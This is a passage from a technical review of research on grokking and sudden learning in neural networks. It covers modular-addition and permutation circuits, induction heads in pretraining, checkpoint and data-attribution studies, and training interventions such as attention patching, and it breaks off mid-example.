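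The measures also do not predict when the jump will come. In all five runs with different seeds, the networks had memorized the training set by about epoch 1,400, but the times at which they formed the circuit and completed the cleanup varied from run to run. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict the transition. A falling restricted loss would indicate that a jump is more likely, but not whether it is 1,000 or 10,000 epochs away.

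The circuit alone cannot explain the delay, because networks that learn without a delay also have the circuit. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalized right away, those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, and those trained on 10 or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. The networks that generalized used the same method whether or not they had memorized first, although one trained on 80% of the table fits the description less well than the others. The delay also depended on the size of the clock. With 30% of the sums modulo 401, which is more than 48,000 examples, the networks generalized immediately at every strength of weight decay the researchers tried.

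Weight decay is another part of the explanation that lies outside the circuit. In a run without it, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit did not form. Nanda and colleagues conclude that their networks need weight decay or some other form of regularization (a restriction during training that favors simpler solutions) to grok. Dropout also led to grokking in several runs. But Power and colleagues' division network generalized without weight decay after hundreds of thousands of steps, so Nanda and colleagues' run without it might have ended differently if it had been much longer.

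How the circuit forms during training is harder to explain. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which should lower the loss. Such steps would not obviously build a circuit with several parts, because no part is useful until the others exist. Nanda and colleagues consider three possibilities. The weights may change at random until they form a working circuit. The parts may form one by one, each of them useful for something else at first. Or the random initial weights may already contain weak versions of many circuits, and training strengthens those that help.

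The circuit's long, steady rise before the jump is evidence against pure wandering. The researchers find the last explanation the most plausible, though they suspect that all three play a part. It would also explain why learning is abrupt. Improving any one part barely lowers the loss while all the parts are weak, but it helps more as the others get stronger, so progress accelerates. None of their experiments tests this directly. A direct test would be to strengthen or weaken one part early in training and see whether the timing of the jump changes.

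### The clock and the pizza

Not every network that learns modular addition uses this method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some were ordinary, and others had constant attention, meaning that the attention layer always gave both numbers equal weight. The ordinary ones used what the paper calls the clock algorithm, multiplying coordinates as Nanda's network did. The others could not multiply in the attention layer. They also put the numbers on circles, but then used a different method, which the paper calls the pizza algorithm.

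The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. Consider a twelve-hour clock and four pairs of numbers that all add up to 4:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint from the center | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Toward 2 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | Toward 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | Toward 8 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | None | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on the line that runs through the center from 2 to 8. Every possible sum has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like opposite slices of a pizza. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint. The side of the center the midpoint is on doesn't matter, so the network needs absolute values rather than products. Neurons that output zero for negative totals can easily compute absolute values.

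The last pair shows the weakness of the method. The points 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the center, but those numbers add up to 8, so the network cannot tell the two sums apart. Its score for a candidate is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*) / *p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / *p*)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, and it lowers the network's confidence when the two points are far apart. The second factor is the clock's score.

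This difference can be used to tell the algorithms apart. In one network with constant attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated three of the circles and compared the scores from each with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. Using several circles compensated for the pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite points, since points that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. An ordinary network got 100% right with three.

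Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two designs, using a setting called the attention rate that ran from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Networks with a low rate mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly learned the clock algorithm. The change came over a fairly narrow range of rates, though some networks may have used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate, and they suggest this is because extra width helps the neurons more than it helps attention.

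All the networks in this comparison got every test sum right, so the algorithm a network uses can change abruptly at a threshold even when the accuracy curve is flat.

Clocks and pizzas together cover only a minority of the networks, because the comparison includes only those whose number codes formed nearly perfect circles. These were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left their analysis for later work. The cutoff for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used a rough version of one of the two algorithms.

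### Two accounts of the same network

Networks trained on modular addition did not all use the same method. For permutations, two teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed about its method.

A permutation is a reordering of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out two in a row always gives another permutation. Power and colleagues had used this task too. It is an example of group multiplication, where a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. Modular addition is another example, but with permutations the order matters. Swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

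Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks by one method, of which the clock is a special case. Mathematicians can represent each operation in a group by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations. In their account, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer.

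A group has several such representations, and the network they studied most closely used two. The sign representation records only whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, which narrows 120 candidates to 60. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and is enough to identify the answer. Scores calculated from these two representations accounted for about 85% of the variation in the network's logits, and removing the rest did not raise the loss. Removing the standard representation's product from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

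Chughtai and colleagues also measured restricted and excluded loss on this network and found the same three phases, so the pattern is not limited to modular addition. The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. Another run had two jumps because the network learned two representations at different times. A single task can therefore produce more than one jump, and the number may depend on chance.

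Chance also had a large influence on the finished networks. Across 50 seeds, the networks differed in how many representations they learned and which ones, though the pair of sign and standard was the most common. They learned the standard representation more often than a closely related one that gives better performance for the same weight norm, which fits poorly with the idea that training favors the most efficient circuit.

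Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup for permutations of five and six objects but concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets and checks which sets the answer belongs to, rather than multiplying matrices. The simplest check is whether the answer is an even or odd permutation, since these combine like even and odd numbers under addition. Every network they trained had at least two neurons for this check.

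The other checks work on the positions of the objects. For example, one check is whether the combined permutation moves object A to the last place. It does if the first permutation moves A to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to the last place. A neuron can give the first permutation one of five values, 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts A. It then gives the second permutation the opposite of the value for the place whose contents move to the last place. The two values cancel exactly when the places match. A neuron also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. With five objects and five places there are 25 such checks, and together they identify the permutation. The permutations that pass a given check form a set that mathematicians call a coset, and similar checks are possible with other kinds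 of coset.

Stander and colleagues first noticed a pattern when they plotted the inputs to a single neuron, which took only a few distinct values. Almost every neuron behaved this way, and the values matched the cosets of some subgroup.

Both accounts could fit the same network. Suppose the network combines the position checks by counting how many of the five objects a candidate puts in the right place. The right answer scores 5, and no wrong answer scores more than 3. The matrix account, using the standard representation, predicts scores exactly 1 lower for every candidate. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the two accounts predict the same output. In this case, the close fit between the predicted and actual logits supports the coset account as strongly as it supports the matrix account.

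To decide between the two explanations, researchers have to look at the network's intermediate steps, where the evidence for matrix multiplication is weaker. In the neurons assigned to the standard representation, the product of the two matrices accounted for only 11% of the variation, although ablations showed that this 11% was the part that mattered. A network that checked positions would also have information about the combined permutation in its neurons, so this result does not settle the question either. The discrete values that Stander and colleagues found are more specific evidence, since matrix multiplication gives no obvious reason to expect them. They also tested their circuit with causal experiments, but they write that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

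Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to bring the two accounts together in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They describe a further structure, the ρ-set circuit (ρ is the usual symbol for a representation), and tested their explanation with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy, with less computation than running the network on every input. If the explanation misses something important, the guarantee will be weak.

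For permutations of five objects there are only 14,400 inputs, so anyone can measure the accuracy directly. A proof is useful because it measures how much of the network's behavior an explanation accounts for. An ablation can appear to support a vague or partly wrong description, as the dispute over these networks shows, but a proof has to account for everything that could change the answer. Even so, a strong guarantee does not rule out other explanations that would do as well.

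### Whether an explanation can be unique

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could single out one explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all either true or false, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One such function is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so one might expect the network's internals to show which it uses.

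Méloux and colleagues found that reverse engineering often did not yield a single explanation of a network's behavior. Several different circuits could reproduce the behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also used causal tests, in which researchers change an internal value and check that the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Different algorithms passed these tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

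The result is a reason for caution about the tests, but it may not apply fully to the networks that grok. A function of two or three true-or-false inputs has at most eight cases, so many different explanations can fit it. An explanation of addition modulo 113 has to fit 12,769 sums, with 113 logits for each. Researchers could tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart because they imply different predictions about sums of numbers that lie opposite each other. It is much harder to tell algorithms apart when their predictions agree, as with the permutation networks.

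Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also proposes a common framework for judging such claims, and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. It cites recent calls for explanations to be reproducible and falsifiable.

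Only some claims depend on there being a unique account of how a network works. In the permutation networks, both accounts place the useful information in the same part of the output, so the finding that this part grew long before the test score rose would probably hold whichever account is right. But the accounts divide the computation into different steps, so a claim about which step formed last, and therefore held up all the others, would depend on which account is right.

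## Observation of large models during pretraining

Researchers can trace almost every step a small network takes to do modular addition, and they can retrain it with as many random seeds as they like, but they can usually do neither with language models of several billion weights. Most of the evidence about these larger models comes from checkpoints that developers saved during a single pretraining run. Testing the checkpoints in order shows when a behavior changed and what else changed inside the model at about the same time, but showing that one change caused the other takes further evidence.

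### A circuit for repeated text

The best-known example involves attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the tokens A B C and later A B again. A model that predicts only from how common each token is would not assign C a higher probability because it followed A B earlier.

An induction head solves this using a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head gives each position information about the previous token, so the position of C records that B came just before it. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head attends to the position after an earlier B, which holds C, and raises C's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same operation favors "sat", then "on". It works even for tokens that never appeared together in training, so it is a general rule rather than a table of common phrases.

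Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They scored each attention head on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only copying helps. They also measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text in the same passage to improve predictions, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

In models with more than one layer, both measures rose in the same window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early in it. The change also left a visible bump in the training loss, where most new abilities would not show up because the loss averages over so many tokens. No scheduled change in the training settings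 coincided with the window.

Predictions for single tokens fit the copying explanation well. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language would not produce that error.

Model size made little difference to when induction heads formed. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using only batch size and context length predicts the timing. Whether the heads form at all depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of neighboring words recur in the training text.

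### Cause and coincidence

Two changes in the same window could share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may learn at that point to combine information across layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so the coincidence in timing there is weaker evidence that one change caused the other.

To test the link between induction heads and in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that every head could directly use information about the preceding token, which induction heads normally get from a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models built only from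 attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head only shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint. The architecture experiment comes closer to showing that the formation of induction heads produced the ability.

Olsson and colleagues had no such removal tests for their full-scale models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

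| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with neuron layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In 2024, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* also found that loss fell suddenly just as induction heads formed, in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

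The score stays constant after the window even though the losses at the 50th and the 500th token both keep falling, so it can also hide later learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2, a family of open models with published checkpoints, for more demanding abilities. Each prompt gave the model labeled examples and a new one to label. When labels recurred in the prompt, models with 1 and 7 billion weights copied a repeated label from the first checkpoint onward. The earliest checkpoints came after 21 and 42 billion tokens, far too late to show when copying began. When each label appeared only once, the model had to find the one that belonged to the right class. The larger model managed this on about two-thirds of 30 prompts by 630 billion tokens, and the smaller one never did.

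### A search for grokking in pretraining

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports grokking during the pretraining of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Pretraining would seem to leave little room for grokking, because the model is trained on most passages only about once. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

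Li and colleagues studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints across four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry. They sampled 10,000 training passages per domain. They counted a passage as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a cutoff and within 0.05 of its final value. They matched each test question to the checkpoint from which the model answered it correctly with at most one later error.

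They then grouped passages and questions by these dates and paired groups whose texts were similar. In four mathematics pairs, the loss on the passages leveled off before accuracy on the questions jumped. The delay was longer for passages memorized later. They call this local grokking because different groups of data went through it at different times.

The jumps in these curves result from how the groups were formed. Suppose a model learns nothing over ten checkpoints and has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly at each one. If we select the questions it gets wrong at checkpoint 5 and right at every later checkpoint, the group will score 0% at checkpoint 5 and 100% afterward, even though the model never changed. Allowing one later error makes the jump smaller but does not remove it. The flat loss also results from the selection, which excluded passages whose loss kept changing.

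The pairing uses only the similarity of the texts, so it does not fix the delay between the two events in this way. But Li and colleagues concentrated on passages memorized early, which leave more checkpoints to observe afterwards. Most questions will then be dated later than the passages, whether or not the two are connected.

Their benchmark scores for whole domains avoid the grouping problem. These scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized many passages, and mathematics and code needed more memorized passages than the other two domains. However, the number of memorized passages can only go up, so any score that improves late will do so after the model has memorized many passages.

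The timing of the changes is also imprecise. Judging by the steps at which groups qualified, the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart. A change could have taken one step or most of that interval, and a delay of one checkpoint could be much shorter or longer than 120,000 steps.

A more basic problem is that a low loss doesn't show that the model has memorized a passage. Li and colleagues set each domain's cutoff so that 20 to 25% of the passages qualified before the end of training. For chemistry, they tried cutoffs from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and at 1.5 about 22%. These probabilities are far below what reciting a passage would require. A model could do as well on text it has never seen, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage may settle before training reaches it. They add that earlier research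 might have called this generalization. If so, the supposed delay between memorizing and generalizing may be a delay between two kinds of generalization, predicting ordinary text and answering exam questions.

### What the routers add

Li and colleagues also tracked each passage's route through the experts. They counted how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one passage's sequence of experts into another's, and measured how similar the routing was in neighboring layers. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, their routes kept becoming more alike and changed more smoothly from layer to layer.

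Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy. Across the four domains, the correlation was between −0.93 and −0.98 for the distance between routes and between 0.92 and 0.99 for smoothness, compared with −0.07 to 0.79 for the training loss. But these figures include only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the reported rank correlations are consistent with only four to six checkpoints per domain. With so few points, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues compared their measures with several losses but not with the simplest alternative, the number of training steps.

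The paper does offer several controls:

- Removing the 10% of test questions that the model had most likely seen in training.
- Changing the loss cutoffs and the rule for which experts count as part of a route, which left the trend in place.
- Comparing mathematics passages with code passages, whose routes did not steadily converge. A general drift toward similar routes therefore does not explain the result.
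- Measuring how evenly the router spread its choices over the experts, which accounted for only about 6% of the variation in distance.
- Repeating the analysis on a model with 55 million weights, which showed the same trends in routing.

These are good reasons to believe that routing within a domain keeps changing after the loss on those passages has leveled off, but none of them addresses how the test groups were formed. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't help much either, because it assumes a fixed router, while the observed router keeps changing.

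Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so a rise in benchmark scores may partly reflect how easily a checkpoint learns the required format. Grouping the questions in advance, for example by topic, would test local grokking better, especially with more closely spaced checkpoints.

### Abilities that come and go

Studies often use checkpoints that are too far apart to show sudden changes in detail. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which skills appear in nine models, using about 20 checkpoints from each, roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Induction heads form in about an eighth of that interval, so their entire formation could fall between two checkpoints.

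Performance can change sharply between neighboring checkpoints and then change back. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested open checkpoints with prompts that offer a tempting shortcut. In one test, the prompt contained solved arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new problem whose answer broke the sequence. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of these new problems after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

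Wen and colleagues found similar reversals in other tests. In one, the prompt gave about 90 harmless biographical details about a historical figure. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the model identified him as Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints.

Ordinary test noise probably did not cause the swings, because scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. The swings also appeared in a continuous score, the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the tempting wrong answer. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not eliminate them. Larger models chose the right answer more often, but even they relied on shortcuts in harder tasks.

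The general method and the shortcut may both persist while the balance between them shifts, as happened with the two circuits in modular addition, so this evidence does not imply that a circuit vanished and formed again. Because the same shortcut is available on every question in a test, a modest shift could reverse nearly every answer at once. A continuous score based on probabilities would swing too.

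Wen and colleagues also showed that one more training step barely changes the probabilities. This rules out extreme instability from step to step, but the probabilities could still shift gradually over the 20 billion tokens between checkpoints.

They suggest that general circuits compete for limited capacity with simpler ones formed earlier, and that recent training data determines which prevail. In a preliminary experiment, they selected data according to how the model had behaved after first training on it. Further training on the selected data made the model more consistent in using the shortcut or in avoiding it, depending on which behavior they had selected for. This is evidence that the data plays a role, but the experiment didn't measure capacity.

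These reversals mean that any jump in a checkpoint study could be misleading. If a test favors the shortcut at one checkpoint and the general method at the next, researchers may conclude that the model has just acquired an ability it had long before. Li and colleagues' rule would hide such cases, because it selects questions that the model keeps answering correctly. Each curve also comes from one run, and Baherwani and colleagues found that when an ability appears varies widely between runs.

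### Facts inserted into ongoing training

Researchers who compare checkpoints have to guess which training text produced a change. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, instead added the text themselves. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted 120 fictional passages written by GPT-4, such as an account of a government on Mars, into the normal data.

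Chang and colleagues trained the models on each passage either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps, with the repeats either word for word or paraphrased. After every step, they measured the log probability of short phrases that completed a sentence about the passage. Some test sentences repeated the original wording, others paraphrased it, and the hardest required the model to combine several sentences.

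Each exposure raised the log probability within a few dozen steps, after which it fell until the next exposure. The gain was largest for the original wording and smallest for combined facts, and it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. The gain did not grow significantly between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, so the models did not suddenly become better at learning facts during that period.

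The share of the gain that the model retained fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although their formula is logarithmic. Exact repetition gave larger gains than paraphrasing, but the model also forgot faster. At the earliest checkpoint, the model forgot the original wording at a rate of 0.26 after exact repetition and 0.20 after paraphrases.

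Small gains can produce a late correct answer. Suppose that an exposure adds 0.6 to the log probability of a fact and that the model loses 0.1 before the next, which leaves a net gain of 0.5. The right answer starts at 0.1%, and the strongest wrong answer stays at 20%:

| Exposures | Probability of the right answer | Model's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.7% | Wrong |
| 8 | 5.5% | Wrong |
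| 10 | 15% | Wrong |
| 11 | 24% | Right |

The model learns no more from the eleventh exposure than from the first, but its answer changes only after the eleventh. If the gap between exposures were long enough for the model to lose the full 0.6, its answer would never change, however long it trained. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still permits learning the learnability threshold. Forgetting is thus an alternative to Gu and colleagues' capacity explanation.

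Chang and colleagues measured the gains and the forgetting directly, but they estimated the threshold by extending their forgetting curves to the point where nothing would remain. They warn that the true threshold may differ and may vary with the type of fact. When they reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, but the estimated number of tokens until complete forgetting was dozens of times smaller. So the threshold, if there is one, depends on the training settings as well as on how often the fact appears.

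This kind of accumulation makes sudden recall of a single fact unsurprising. It does not by itself predict a jump in average recall, because common facts would reach the threshold for recall earlier than rare ones. The invented biographies in Gu and colleagues' main experiments were all equally common, so they would reach it at similar times. Chang and colleagues' experiment also starts too late to show how a model first becomes able to store facts. The only hint is that the smaller model's earliest checkpoint behaved erratically, which led them to suggest that stable learning may require a minimum amount of prior training.

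### From an answer back to the documents

Data attribution works in the opposite direction, from a model's answer to the training documents that made it more likely. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the results. Since this is impossible for millions of documents, researchers estimate the effect with influence functions:

influence ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*

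Here *L* is the model's loss on the document, and *f* is the log probability of the answer. The gradient, ∇, describes how a quantity changes when each weight changes slightly. Training on the document moves the weights against ∇*L*, and ∇*f* shows whether that movement makes the answer more likely. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for larger movements in directions where the loss is flat.

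Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, then searched the top 500 documents for each question:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
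|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For mathematics, the same documents tended to influence different questions of the same type, and many of these documents showed a method. Of 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line through two points, 16 had the procedure, as code or a formula, among their 100 most influential documents with the smaller model, and all 20 did with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply general procedures to such problems rather than look up stored answers.

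This is useful evidence about the difference between facts and rules, but the estimates are rough. Scoring every training document for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. If an answer depended on a few rare documents, the sample could easily have missed them. The calculation also treats layers as independent and ignores the attention weights and the influence of later fine-tuning. Removing influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but Ruis and colleagues could test this only on fine-tuning data. Because the scores describe a finished model, they do not show when it learned a procedure or whether it did so suddenly.

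Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, come closer to explaining a jump because they traced how a circuit forms instead of tracing a final answer. They replaced *f* with a measure of how well an induction head works and considered only that head's weights. They used four of the smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, which are small enough to retrain through the period when the heads form.

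The most influential passages were highly repetitive and included LaTeX, XML, tables and even meaningless strings. When Chen and colleagues blocked the model from learning from the top passages, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Inserting extra copies made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random passages had almost no effect. In both cases the heads eventually reached similar strength, so the selected passages mostly affected the timing.

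In-context learning rose and fell with the strength of the heads in these experiments. This result adds to Olsson and colleagues' evidence from small models, though repetitive text could also teach a model to use context in other ways. Chen and colleagues concede that a hidden common cause is still possible. Their scores also count only the data's direct effects on a head, so they miss data that affects the head through the earlier head it depends on.

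The heads' scores jumped, although the influential passages were spread evenly over training. To check whether particular data triggered the jump, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential passages in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the smallest model's training, about 3 billion tokens in, with influential passages from earlier or later in training. These also worked better than random ones. The heads continued to develop even when the model learned from only 5% of the passages.

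So a sudden supply of special data wasn't necessary for the jump. Chen and colleagues propose that the model accumulates evidence steadily and that the head forms quickly once the evidence passes a critical amount. This proposal fits the results but doesn't explain why steady accumulation should produce a fast change or what sets the critical amount.

The swaps also do not show that a passage has the same effect at every stage of training, since all the replacements went into the same 100 steps. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) found that one sample's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. An attribution score from a single checkpoint may therefore be weak evidence of what the same text taught the model earlier.

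## Interventions during training

Chen, Luo and Pan made induction heads form earlier or later by changing the training text. Researchers can also change part of the network while it learns. They can supply that part fully formed, strengthen it, weaken it or block it, and then see whether the jump comes earlier or later.

Intervening during training gives stronger evidence than comparing checkpoints, which leaves open whether two changes share a cause. If researchers start a new run with a fully formed attention head already in place and the score jumps at step 1,000 instead of step 5,000, the lack of that head must have delayed the jump in the original run.

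Removing a part from a trained network doesn't establish whether learning needs that part. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a part can become as useless as the human tailbone and still be so entangled with the rest that the network fails without it. Training the network without the part from the start gives the other parts a chance to adapt, so a lasting failure is better evidence that learning needs the part.

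### A plateau before the first fact

Zucchet and colleagues trained models only on their invented biographies. The main model had eight layers and 44 million weights, not counting its embeddings. Each time the model saw a biography, it was newly assembled from randomly chosen sentence templates in random order, so the model almost never saw the same text twice.

To find out when a model starts to know anything about individuals, they calculated a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of an ideal model that knows which values each attribute can take but nothing about any one person. A model can get below this baseline only by knowing something about particular people. There are 200 possible universities, so the ideal model gives the right one a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of ln 200, or 5.3. Averaged over all six attributes, the baseline is about 6.8.

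Learning went through three phases. The loss first fell quickly to the baseline as the model learned the possible values. It then plateaued there, with accuracy near zero. Finally, the loss dropped below the baseline and accuracy rose as the model learned who had studied where.

The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so a plateau twice as long contains the same number of biographies of each person. Zucchet and colleagues think this supports a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the values belong to that person. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay, and in models with up to 400 million weights.

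### Attention patching

Earlier research had worked out roughly how language models recall such facts. Suppose the model has to complete "Ada Berg took her degree at". The first attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token, "Berg". Layers of neurons then retrieve stored facts about Ada Berg, and the last attention layer carries the relevant one to the final word, "at", where the model predicts what comes next.

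Zucchet and colleagues suspected that this last link was delaying learning. Training traces each error back along the connections that produced the prediction. As long as the end of the sentence draws little information from the name, most of the correction goes to words such as "degree", and little reaches the place where the model has to store the fact.

They tested the idea with a method they call attention patching:

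1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and save checkpoints.
2. Start a new model from the same initial weights.
3. Run one of the saved checkpoints on the same training text, and make the new model use its attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token draws from each earlier one.
4. Train the rest of the new model as usual.

The new model had no plateau when it was given attention patterns from after the original model's plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally helped more than earlier ones, so attention had been improving while the loss stayed flat.

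Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mostly to words that reveal the type of attribute, such as "degree", and little to the name. This shows that the benefit came from attention to the right tokens rather than from extra training in general.

The reference model already knew the same people, so its attention patterns might have carried hints about individuals. In other experiments, something a model had learned about recall carried over to new people, so such hints are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of people after another, it generally learned the later groups more easily, until the learning rate became very low.

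When a trained model continued training only on facts about new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns hardly changed. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the loss in a small network without attention, which suggests that training had overwritten facts in the neuron layers. Facts and the mechanism for finding them therefore seem to be largely in different parts of the network.

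When the model began to recall the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in that data. This would make sense if it had learned a general lookup that it applied to any name.

The bottleneck probably isn't specific to attention, though. The same plateau appeared when Zucchet and colleagues replaced attention with recurrent layers, which pass information from one token to the next. Any network has to learn to connect the name with the place where it needs the fact.

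### Fewer people first

If the same circuit recalls facts about every person, a model could learn it from a few people who appear often in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the *i*-th most common person appear with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α. Everyone is equally common at α = 0, while at α = 1 the most common person appears ten times as often as the tenth most common.

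The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. Greater imbalance lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people it saw most. Even the best imbalance made the model slower to learn the rare people.

A warm-up, in which the model trains on a subset of the people before training on everyone equally, reduces this problem. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, a model with a warm-up recalled 94.9% of the facts. For comparison, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model without a warm-up for the same 16,000 steps on only 83,000 people. It recalled 97.7% of the facts about them, which would be only about 63% of the facts about all 128,000.

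The model with the warm-up saw each person only about 16 times on average. The number of exposures needed to learn a fact therefore depends on what the model has already learned. The result also complicates the idea that more data triggers a jump, because the jump came sooner when the model started with fewer distinct facts.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a similar effect in a task with no facts to store. The prompt listed pairs of symbols and then gave one symbol again, and the model had to supply its partner, which an induction head can do. Repeating the relevant symbol within the prompt cut the training needed before the jump by a factor of up to four, and making two symbols more common across prompts cut it by a factor of up to two. With too much repetition, the model learned shortcuts, such as giving the most frequent partner,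 that failed on prompts without repetition.

### Strengthening and weakening attention

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied a task in which the right attention pattern is known in advance. In their moving-window sum, a model reads 16 numbers and writes 16 more. The first output copies the first input, and every later output is the sum of two neighboring inputs, modulo 17. A shorter example would be:

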